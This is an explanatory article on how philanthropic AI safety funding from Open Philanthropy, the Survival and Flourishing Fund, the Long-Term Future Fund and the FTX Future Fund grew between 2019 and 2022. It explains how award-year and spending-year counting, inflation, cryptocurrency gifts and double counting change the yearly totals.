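# Growth of philanthropic AI safety budgets, 2019 to 2022

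## The funders and the field before 2019

AI safety philanthropy is private giving to research, policy and training work that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2022, a few donors with fortunes from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency funded most of this work done outside companies. Some had started years earlier, when the field spent only a few million dollars a year.

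Other people use "AI safety" more broadly, to cover fairness, privacy, disinformation or the effects of AI on jobs. The figures here exclude those subjects, as does McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025. The choice of definition greatly affects how important philanthropy looks. McAleese put ordinary academic funding at anywhere from $220,000 to $64 million a year, with the high figure including university work on related topics such as transparency and robustness. His best guess for a normal year was about $1 million, because he believed that donors already funded most university groups working on the narrower problem. Companies paid for their own safety teams. He valued those at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at roughly $32 million a year, but Anthropic and Conjecture did not exist before 2021.

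Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that a philanthropic organisation, separate from academia, industry and government, might be well placed to support work on the risks of AI. This explains why donors might want to fund that work. Almost nobody else funded it in the early years, but the argument does not show that nobody else would have.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy was the largest of these funders. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. McAleese put Moskovitz's wealth at more than $12 billion.

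Open Philanthropy advises these two donors and has no endowment of its own. According to its *Governance* page, its staff typically recommend grants to a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, from which donors propose gifts) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and most of the money in that fund comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Moskovitz chaired Open Philanthropy's board, and Tuna sat on it. The AI safety budget therefore depended on how much two people were willing to give, and in part on the price of their shares. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, which it attributed to its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

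Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype and later invested in technology companies, including DeepMind. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) cited an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and also donated in cryptocurrency, because selling it first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he set his minimum giving for 2021 at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That price was $718.11, so he was committed to giving at least $14.4 million.

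Until 2019 much of Tallinn's money reached other organisations through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch had set up to support researchers. BERI then decided to hand this work on, and Critch established the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support and a starting grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had come from Tallinn. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide what to give.

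The evaluation follows the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The funders appoint a small group of recommenders (six in the first round, at the end of 2019). For each applicant, every recommender draws a marginal utility curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. By 2021 three settings defined each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those points. The funders decide how much money each recommender directs. Software then cycles through the recommenders, each time sending $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, until the money runs out. Recommenders can also assign a value to "hold", an imaginary applicant that represents saving the money for a later round.

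Suppose, as an invented example, that one recommender has $290,000 to direct. She rates the first dollar to applicant A at 10 and the first dollar to applicant B at 6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for A and $300,000 for B. The software gives the first $80,000 to A, at which point A's next dollar is also worth 6. It then splits the rest so that the two values fall together, and the money runs out when both reach 3, with $140,000 for A and $150,000 for B. If A had convinced her that it could use $400,000, with the first dollar still worth 10, A would get about $218,000 and B about $72,000. An applicant therefore gains from having a credible plan for spending a lot as well as from being good.

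Each recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process directs money separately, so an applicant needs the support of one enthusiast, not a majority. The *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) presented this as deliberate. Any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the funders could still make the grant, and in that first round they could also adjust the final amounts. The announcement listed SFF and Tallinn as separate sources, sometimes for the same applicant. The AI research organisation Ought, for example, appears with $100,000 from SFF and $150,000 from Tallinn. The announcement also listed grants for longevity research and charter cities, so not all of SFF's total counts as AI safety funding.

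The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) works on a smaller scale. It is one of four funds that take donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement concerned with finding the most useful ways to give. It often funds individuals for things such as a few months of independent research or a change of career. McAleese found that the median AI safety grant was $25,000 at LTFF, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) payout report records a single grant of $14,838 to the newly founded BERI, which had asked for $50,000. About 40% of LTFF's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' grants together without subtracting that share would count it twice.

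The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and closed that November.

### From investigation to payment

A grant from Open Philanthropy usually began with a phone call rather than an application. According to Open Philanthropy's account of its process, which includes figures for 2023, a staff investigator talks to a possible grantee about plans, budget and likely difficulties, typically over one to three months. If the case looks strong, the investigator writes it up for senior leaders, who decide within a week or two whether to give conditional approval. The grants team then settles the paperwork and formally recommends the grant to an outside partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or Good Ventures. The partner does legal checks, makes the final decision and sends the money. After payment, the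 investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and looks into a renewal when the term ends. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* keeps these steps and adds an earlier one for some grants, in which senior staff say whether an idea is worth investigating.

Open Philanthropy could not legally promise money before the partner had approved it, but in practice grantees faced very little risk. Of more than 3,500 grants that it had formally recommended, over 99.5% went through, and grantees themselves had asked to cancel most of the others. In 2023, the median wait for payment after conditional approval was 25 days for an American nonprofit and 52 days for a university.

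The long delay is between payment and use. A university may take months to hire anyone, and many grants cover several years of work even though the public record shows the full sum under a single award date. SFF's lists consist of recommendations, and SFF warned in its first announcement that some of the grants might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange.

### The field in 2016 and 2017

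The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the best early count of the field's size, and it measures spending instead of awards. It added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines, and tried to assign each dollar to the year when the work happened. The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. Most were very small. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

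The Centre forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017, calling the figure "a very loose guess". McAleese, citing the same work, gives about $9 million. By either figure, spending had grown roughly fivefold or sixfold in three years from almost nothing, though not all of that growth paid for extra research. The Centre costed each company researcher at $300,000 a year, so when someone left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, measured spending on that person could rise tenfold even if their work barely changed.

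Donors' wealth was already affecting how much money the field received. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which paid for a round of research grants. The Centre assumed that grantees would spend none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016 and the rest later. Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* links several donations MIRI received that year to people who had grown rich from the rise.

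In May 2016, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of its arrival within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more.

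Karnofsky admitted that he had little evidence to go on. In one survey of prominent researchers, the median answer put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2024, and the mean answer put the same chance on 2034, but he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He found extrapolating trends in computing power even less helpful. He gave more weight to long conversations about recent progress and remaining obstacles with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they did not represent the field.

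This was a weakly supported forecast, and Karnofsky did not expect it to convince many readers, but it is hard to find better evidence of what the largest funder believed. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. Four years later came GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. GPT-3 may have changed how much Open Philanthropy gave, but it could not have caused its decision to enter the field.

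The first very large grant followed in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, paid over three years at $10 million a year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old, and Open Philanthropy noted that most of its work aimed to advance the state of the art in AI rather than safety. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence at OpenAI. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

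Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant partly on the previous year's forecast. It reasoned that its AI work would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It added that OpenAI had other large sources of funding, so even $30 million would not make it dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers may reasonably give Open Philanthropy's judgement less weight because of these ties.

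No other grant in the field came near OpenAI's $30 million. In the same month, Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute just under $2 million. It also gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $3.75 million over three years in 2017, up from $500,000 in 2016, when doubts about MIRI's research approach had held the amount down. Counted in full in the year they were awarded, the three grants totaled $35.7 million, more than three times what the Centre for Effective Altruism expected the entire field to spend in 2017. It is debatable whether the OpenAI grant counts as safety funding, and without it the total is $5.7 million.

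## How much was granted each year, and why the counts differ

The four funders awarded at least $57 million for AI safety in 2019, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, and about $115 million in 2022. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars and counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF | LTFF | Future Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
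| 2019 | at least 57 | 0.2 | under 3 | not yet open | at least 57 |
| 2020 | at most 124 for 2020 and 2021 together | 1.9 | under 3 | not yet open | at most 134 for 2020 and 2021 together |
| 2021 | (see 2020) | 5.1 | under 3 | not yet open | (see 2020) |
| 2022 | 72 | 6.2 | 5 | 32 | 115 |

Open Philanthropy's database lists 47 grants for 2022 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", totaling $72.3 million. The five largest make up two-thirds of that. An earlier version of McAleese's survey, which used the same database, gave a total of about $73 million for the year.

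The figure for 2019 is a minimum because it leaves out smaller grants, which would raise it somewhat. Most of it comes from one award. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Open Philanthropy also gave $2.3 million to the 2019 class of its AI Fellowship, which supports researchers in machine learning.

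The cumulative totals limit how much Open Philanthropy could have granted in 2020 and 2021. McAleese counts about $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety up to 2023, including $46 million in 2023. Subtracting 2022 and 2023 leaves $217 million up to the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy granted $36 million of that to OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2016 and 2017, and at least $57 million in 2019, so it granted at most about $124 million in 2020 and 2021 combined. Its average for those two years was therefore below its 2022 figure, though one of the two years may have been above it.

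The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of the grants from its rounds. Across all causes, they total $1.8 million in 2019, $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 and $18.2 million in 2022. The table counts only recipients that worked mainly on AI safety or AI policy, such as MIRI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center. The list omits Tallinn's own grants from the last round of 2019, including $150,000 to Ought, so the 2019 figures are a little low.

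Some decisions about which recipients to count are close calls, and they matter because the sums are small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, including suffering caused by AI, received $1.2 million from SFF in 2021. The table excludes this grant and shows SFF's AI safety grants rising from $5.1 million in 2021 to $6.2 million in 2022. Including it would raise the 2021 total to $6.3 million and turn the rise into a very slight fall.

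The Long-Term Future Fund is the smallest of the four and the hardest to reconstruct. In the earlier version of his survey, McAleese estimated that the fund granted about $10 million in 2022, half of it for AI safety, and $7.7 million for AI safety since it began, which leaves less than $3 million for AI safety before 2022. In the January 2025 version, he gives $10 million for AI safety since 2017, including $4.3 million in 2023, which implies $5.7 million through the end of 2022. The two estimates differ by up to $2 million, but even an error of that size would barely change the yearly totals.

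For the Future Fund, McAleese estimates $20 million in AI safety grants from February to June 2022 and $32 million by August.

### Award year or spending year

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. How the grant is recorded doesn't affect CHAI's budget, but it does affect the yearly totals. Recording all of it in 2021 makes giving appear to drop by $11 million between 2021 and 2022. Spreading it evenly adds $2.2 million to each year from 2021 to 2025, so the grant has no effect on the change between those two years.

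McAleese cites this grant to explain why Open Philanthropy's totals vary so much from year to year. A commenter on Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a spreadsheet of grants by funders connected with effective altruism, noticed the same problem in animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had made several large grants in 2021 that paid out over two or three years, so funding seemed to fall in 2022.

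Yearly totals for Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship depend on whether grants are counted when awarded or spread over the years they cover. Open Philanthropy gave $2.3 million to the 2019 class, $2.3 million to the 2020 class, $1.0 million to the 2021 class and $1.84 million to the 2022 class, so yearly awards fell by about a fifth between 2019 and 2022. The 2022 grant covers five years. If the earlier grants did too, and each was paid out evenly, these four classes cost $0.5 million in 2019, $0.9 million in 2020, $1.1 million in 2021 and $1.5 million in 2022, about triple the 2019 figure. Fellows from the 2018 class were also drawing money throughout, which would add the same amount to each year and make the growth less steep.

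The same calculation for the large grants needs one assumption, because the database does not give a term for each award. Suppose that the five largest AI grants of 2022, which total $48.4 million, each lasted three years. The spending attributed to 2022 is then:

- $16.1 million, a third of those five grants
- $22.0 million for the rest of that year's awards, apart from the fellowship
- $11.0 million, a fifth of the CSET grant
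- $2.2 million for CHAI
- $1.5 million for the four fellowship classes

That makes $52.9 million. The same method gives $22.7 million for 2019, made up of $11.0 million for CSET, $10 million for the last year of the OpenAI grant, $1.25 million for the last year of MIRI's 2017 grant and $0.5 million for the fellowship.

| Amounts in millions of dollars | 2019 | 2022 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
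| Open Philanthropy, full amount in the award year | 57 | 72 | 8% |
| Open Philanthropy, large grants spread over their terms | 23 | 53 | 33% |
| All four funders, full amount in the award year | 57 | 115 | 26% |
| All four funders, Open Philanthropy's large grants spread | 23 | 96 | 61% |

Spreading each grant over the years it covers lowers the totals for both years, but it lowers the 2019 total far more. Counting grants in the year they were awarded puts five years of CSET's budget into 2019, the baseline for measuring growth, which makes the later increase look small.

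These growth rates are rough. The 2019 figures omit Open Philanthropy's smaller grants. If those came to $10 million and were all spent that year, Open Philanthropy's growth would be about 2% a year by award and 17% a year by spending. The 2022 spending figure is also too low, because it omits later instalments of other grants made in 2020 and 2021. Spending growth would be 39% a year if the five large 2022 grants were spread over two years, and 27% if they were spread over five.

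Including or excluding OpenAI makes a bigger difference. The last $10 million it received is nearly half of the 2019 spending figure. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety quadrupled between 2019 and 2022.

Award totals show what the funder decided in a given year, so they are better evidence of whether a forecast or an essay changed the funder's mind. Spending totals better reflect how many people were working in the field, but they are still approximate, since a new research group rarely spends a fifth of its money in its first year.

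### Earlier estimates

The careers charity 80,000 Hours published *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* in August 2021. According to McAleese, it used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The CSET grant alone was larger than that, so 80,000 Hours must have spread the grant over several years or counted some or all of it under another heading. Its estimate lies between the $23 million and $57 million in the table above, which is about where a spending estimate that included smaller grants and other donors would fall.

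Maule's total for 2019, across all causes, differed from that of 80,000 Hours. He told a reader that 80,000 Hours seemed to count every entry in Open Philanthropy's database, while he removed areas such as criminal justice reform. Unlike Maule, 80,000 Hours also added best guesses for donors who publish no records.

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI in 2020. The top of this range is five times the bottom, which makes it too wide to show whether funding grew by 10% or by 50% in any one year.

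In a chart covering 2014 to 2024, McAleese reports that total funding rose by about $13 million a year on average. This means funding was about $130 million higher in 2024 than in 2014, but the average doesn't show how it changed in between. From 2019 to 2022, the award totals rose by at most $19 million a year with the Future Fund and $9 million a year without it. McAleese's average falls between these figures, so it is consistent with the totals but is not a close check on them.

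The two broadest data sets do not separate AI in their main charts. Maule combined AI with biosecurity and other work on the long-term future. By about August 2022, he had found $139.5 million in grants for the whole category since January, of which $97 million came from the Future Fund. The 2025 update, *Historical EA funding data*, added SFF's grants and more recent years.

### What funders file under AI

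The most common way to count AI safety grants is to filter a funder's database by topic, but in 2022 this method badly undercounted Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy sometimes gave a grant both a broad label for longtermism and a narrower one for AI, but its downloadable file kept only one of them. A $13 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2022 had both labels and appeared in the file only as longtermism. One of Maule's readers used the file to compare the funders, found $1.8 million for AI from Open Philanthropy and $20 million from the newer Future Fund, and concluded that the Future Fund was giving ten times as much. Maule corrected him. Open Philanthropy's AI grants dated January to June 2022 now total $42 million, about twice the Future Fund's total for the same months.

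The reader's file was also incomplete because Open Philanthropy publishes grants months after making them. In August its records ran only to about June. Maule estimated the full year by dividing the total so far by 0.49, the share of grants made between January and June in earlier years. This works only if large grants are made at the same pace every year. In 2022, a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, came in August.

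A more lasting difficulty is whether to count grants from Open Philanthropy's category "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". These came to $72.5 million in 2022, almost the same as its AI category, so including them all would roughly double Open Philanthropy's AI safety figure for that year. Most should probably be excluded, because they paid for conferences, offices, student groups and summer schools for teenagers, whose participants might go on to work on AI, pandemics or neither.

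Some of this money went to training people for AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on the subject, received $2.0 million in June 2022 under community growth. That year Open Philanthropy made four grants totalling $5.1 million for the alignment training programme MATS, but filed them all under AI. The two organisations serve similar people at different stages of their careers. Adding BlueDot's funding to the AI total would raise it by less than 3%. Also adding all $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and office space for researchers, would bring the increase to 9%.

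Two counts made a year apart with the same method can also differ, because grant labels and amounts can change later. A community growth grant of $58,141 for a course at the University of Illinois now appears under AI in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. The largest AI award of 2022, for alignment projects using deep learning, is listed there at $16.6 million, but at $14.5 million in an earlier copy of Open Philanthropy's records. That change alone would raise Open Philanthropy's 2022 total from $72.3 million to $74.4 million.

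McAleese's figures for SFF changed much more. The earlier version of his survey put SFF's AI safety grants since 2019 at about $30 million, with about $7 million in 2022 and $13 million in the first round of 2023. The January 2025 version gives $53 million in total and $30 million for 2023. If both totals stop at 2023, the amount for 2019 to 2022 rises from $17 million to $23 million, even though those years were already over when he wrote the earlier version.

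He does not explain the revision, but besides adding a year of grants, he probably began to count smaller grants or a wider range of recipients. The average SFF grant fell from $390,000 to $274,000 between the two versions, and the median from $216,000 to $100,000. Dividing each total by its average gives about 77 grants in the first version and 193 in the second, and one more year could hardly account for all of that increase.

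The stricter count in the table gives $13.4 million for the same four years, and SFF's grants for all causes come to $44.8 million. McAleese's two figures fall well inside that range. For 2022 alone, his earlier $7 million is close to the table's $6.2 million. One or two borderline recipients could account for the difference, such as Nonlinear, a group that supports new AI safety projects and received $599,000.

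Individual amounts also need checking. McAleese's examples for 2023 include $325,000 to the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $3,247,000 for that team, about ten times as much.

### Money that passes through two funders

Both SFF and Open Philanthropy give money to LTFF, so adding up all three funders' grants can count some dollars twice. To avoid this, McAleese subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total, which credits the money to the fund that chose the final recipient. Subtracting them from LTFF's total instead would credit the original donor. The combined total would be the same, but each funder's share would differ.

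In 2022, Open Philanthropy's grant categories happened to prevent most double counting. In February it gave $7.8 million for regranting to Effective Altruism Funds, the organisation behind LTFF and three other funds, and recorded this as community growth. Adding its AI grants to LTFF's AI grants therefore counts that money twice only if the total also includes community growth grants.

Tallinn gave LTFF $675,000 and then $1,417,000 in the two SFF rounds of 2021. SFF's AI column in the table excludes both grants because LTFF also supported work on other risks. But the grants are part of the $19.4 million that SFF gave to all causes, so adding LTFF's spending to that figure would double-count up to $2.1 million.

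Open Philanthropy's 40% share of LTFF's $5 million for AI safety in 2022 is $2 million, less than 2% of the year's total. Double counting this money makes LTFF look more independent than it was, but has far less effect on the measured growth of the field.

Double counting is a larger problem in the broader data sets, because Open Philanthropy gives a great deal on GiveWell's advice. Maule subtracted the shared grants from GiveWell's total. *Historical EA funding data* subtracted them from Open Philanthropy's, after finding that Maule seemed to remove any GiveWell grant that named Open Philanthropy as a donor, even when other donors had paid part of it. This is one reason the two data sets differ, but it mostly affects the figures for global health.

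### Inflation, cryptocurrency and unpaid grants

The figures so far are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so the 2019 figure of $57 million would be about $66 million in 2022 prices. After this adjustment, Open Philanthropy's awards grew by at most 10% over the three years, instead of 26%. Measured by spending, they still doubled.

*Historical EA funding data* converts all amounts into 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index, which raises the early years relative to the later ones. One of Maule's readers had suggested this adjustment. Another doubted it, arguing that funders would otherwise have invested the money and should compare it with investment returns, but conceded when a third said the question was what the grants could buy. The discussion also included a proposal to use the wages of knowledge workers instead of consumer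 prices. That would suit AI safety, where most of the money pays salaries, but none of the tallies does it.

Cryptocurrency gifts can dominate the yearly totals. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it $4 million. McAleese's chart includes $25 million given to the Future of Life Institute under "Other", but omits a further gift to the institute worth $665 million. That gift was nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total up to 2023. Including it would make 2021 the highest year by far and make every other change too small to see.

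There is a good case for leaving out the institute's money, since the institute did not spend it in 2021 and was free to use it for work on other risks. The case is weaker for the $19.6 million given to MIRI, which was an AI safety organisation. If a tally includes Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, there is no obvious reason to exclude a larger gift from someone else. The table omits that gift only because the table covers four named funders.

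The Future Fund's $32 million may be too high, because some of the money may never have reached recipients. McAleese stopped counting at the start of August 2022, since recipients had to return many of the payments made in the three months before FTX's bankruptcy. He warns that some of the earlier grants may not have gone through either. Counting only the $20 million awarded by June gives a 2022 total of $103 million, and leaving out the Future Fund entirely gives $83 million.

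### What holds under every method

Giving was higher in 2022 than in 2019 whether or not the count includes the Future Fund, corrects for inflation, or adds $10 million to the 2019 total for Open Philanthropy's smaller grants. The increase is smallest, from about $77 million to $83 million, when the count leaves out the Future Fund and makes both adjustments.

Open Philanthropy was also the largest of the four funders in 2022 under every method. It spent at least $46 million, even if its biggest grants that year were spread over five years, while the Future Fund spent at most $32 million. SFF gave only $18.2 million to all causes, but it grew fastest of the three funders that operated throughout 2019 to 2022. Its total grants rose tenfold over that period, and its AI safety grants rose by more than that from a very small start.

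How fast the total grew depends almost entirely on how multi-year grants are counted. If each grant is counted in full in the year it was awarded, Open Philanthropy's AI budget barely grew in real terms, and the Future Fund accounts for more than half of the rise in the total. If the large grants are spread over the years they cover, Open Philanthropy's spending at least doubled, and the Future Fund accounts for less than half. The spread-out figures are a better starting point for estimating how much the field lost when the Future Fund closed, because they include money that grantees still had from earlier years.

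It is also unclear whether 2022 was the highest year. Open Philanthropy may have awarded more in 2021 than in 2022, and the gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute add at least $45 million to the 2021 total, not counting the $665 million donation. The safest claims about a 2022 peak are about the number of active funders or the money available for new projects.

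## Grants made in 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $55 million grant to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This was about 89% of the AI money it is known to have granted that year. Its other known AI grants came to $6.9 million, including several smaller ones not counted in the yearly table's $57 million minimum.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents or arms races. Open Philanthropy expected rapid AI progress to lead to more calls for government action, and wanted officials to have good advice by then. Its support also depended heavily on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.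 If he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

Open Philanthropy also worried that useful advice might be impossible while the risks were so poorly understood, and that a prominent new think tank might prompt governments to regulate AI too early. It made the grant anyway because it did not expect a better chance soon to improve the advice policymakers received. The grant was so large partly because a new center needs a long-term commitment.

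Open Philanthropy seems to have decided on the grant in 2018. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* listed it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018, and his *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* left it out of the 2019 highlights for that reason. Counting it in 2018 would cut the known 2019 total to $6.9 million, and Open Philanthropy's AI awards would then have grown about tenfold from 2019 to 2022.

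In March 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's AI giving to date at over $110 million, about half of it to CSET. If that figure is comparable with McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy awarded at most $107 million for AI between then and the end of 2021. Subtracting the known grants from later in 2019 and the large 2021 awards to CSET and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) leaves at most about $44 million for 2020, so Open Philanthropy probably awarded less for AI in 2020 than in 2019.

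### Open Philanthropy's smaller grants

The table lists the main smaller grants from these two years for which the month or class is known.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $2,652,500 |
| 2019 class | AI Fellowship | $2,325,000 |
| October 2019 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 |
| November 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), for work with CHAI | $705,000 |
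| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | $1,111,000 |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 |
| February 2020 | Future of Humanity Institute, for doctoral students | $939,263 |
| February 2020 | Wilson Center, for AI policy seminars | $368,440 |
| May 2020 | AI Fellowship | $2,300,000 |
| November 2020 | Future of Life Institute | $176,000 |
| November 2020 | AI Impacts | $50,000 |

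Much of this money supported people early in their careers. According to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, Open Philanthropy chose 10 fellows from more than 380 applicants and supported them for five years, or $46,000 a year each. Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, could use his grant to fund students for three years. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, a copy of the grant record, lists their subjects as robustness, value learning and ways of combining people's preferences. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, the money for CHAI included a year's pay for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired.

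These sums were small next to Open Philanthropy's spending on other catastrophic risks. In September and October 2019, Good Ventures recorded one grant for AI risk, $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute. In the same two months it recorded at least $19.5 million for a pandemic center at Johns Hopkins University.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was the largest that MIRI had ever received. It was worth $3.85 million a year for two years, compared with $1.25 million a year from the 2017 grant and $1.3 million a year from the 2019 grant. MIRI (2020) expected the 2019 and 2020 grants to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. MIRI also received $300,000 from BERI, half of what it had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

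Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic case for and against MIRI much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It did not cite a new view of AI as a reason for the increase. The same committee set two other amounts in 2020: $1.6 million for Ought, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, and $450,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. The larger grant to MIRI is not good evidence that individual members changed their minds about AI, though they may have.

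Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records only $6,243,750 of the MIRI grant, so a tally based on that entry alone would miss 19% of the total. The remaining amount, about $1.46 million, was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to give roughly $5 million a year through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders replaced his share, so MIRI still got the full amount.

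### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began by giving general support to organisations that worked on several risks or on building a community of people concerned about them. SFF reports that its first grants, in the third quarter of 2019, totalled $880,000. The largest were $280,000 to 80,000 Hours and $260,000 to LessWrong, and none went to a group devoted mainly to AI safety research.

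At the end of 2019, SFF and Jaan Tallinn together recommended $2.0 million in grants. Ought received $250,000 of this, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, received $100,000. The Longevity Research Institute received $300,000.

| Amounts in thousands of dollars | First half of 2020 | Second half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's own fund | 650 | 650 |
| Jed McCaleb | 250 | 250 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 920 | 2,705 |
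| Total | 1,820 | 3,605 |

Tallinn supplied the whole increase between the two rounds of 2020. SFF's own fund and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had joined as a funder, each gave the same amount both times. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists Tallinn's largest grants in the second half of the year as $779,000 to CHAI and $543,000 to MIRI. Together they made up almost half of his giving in that round. MIRI and AI Impacts had received about a third of his giving in the first half.

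The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller still. Its *August 2019* payout report lists $415,697 for 13 grantees, an average of about $32,000 each. In 2020 the fund spent $1.4 million, less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI that February. Some of the fund's money went to work outside AI, such as a $3,579 grant, listed in the *November 2020* payout report, for research into why some institutions last for centuries.

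### What funders said limited their giving

In his review of 2018, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had chosen to keep more money in reserve until it was surer of its priorities, and that it might not try to increase its giving significantly for several years. It tentatively expected to devote a large share of its money to the long-term future, but thought that fewer projects in that area were ready for funding. A year later, Karnofsky still planned to maintain the current level of giving, over $200 million a year across all causes, and to treat hiring as a low priority.

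Part of the delay came from research into AI timelines, which are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy wanted to examine claims like Karnofsky's 2016 forecast thoroughly before deciding how to divide its money. The work went slowly because analysts had to learn several fields without becoming expert in any of them, and decide which questions to study in depth. Open Philanthropy had planned to study a range of questions about AI risk, but narrowed the team's work to whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. It added only one person to this work in 2019, and Karnofsky called it "a very hard area to hire for".

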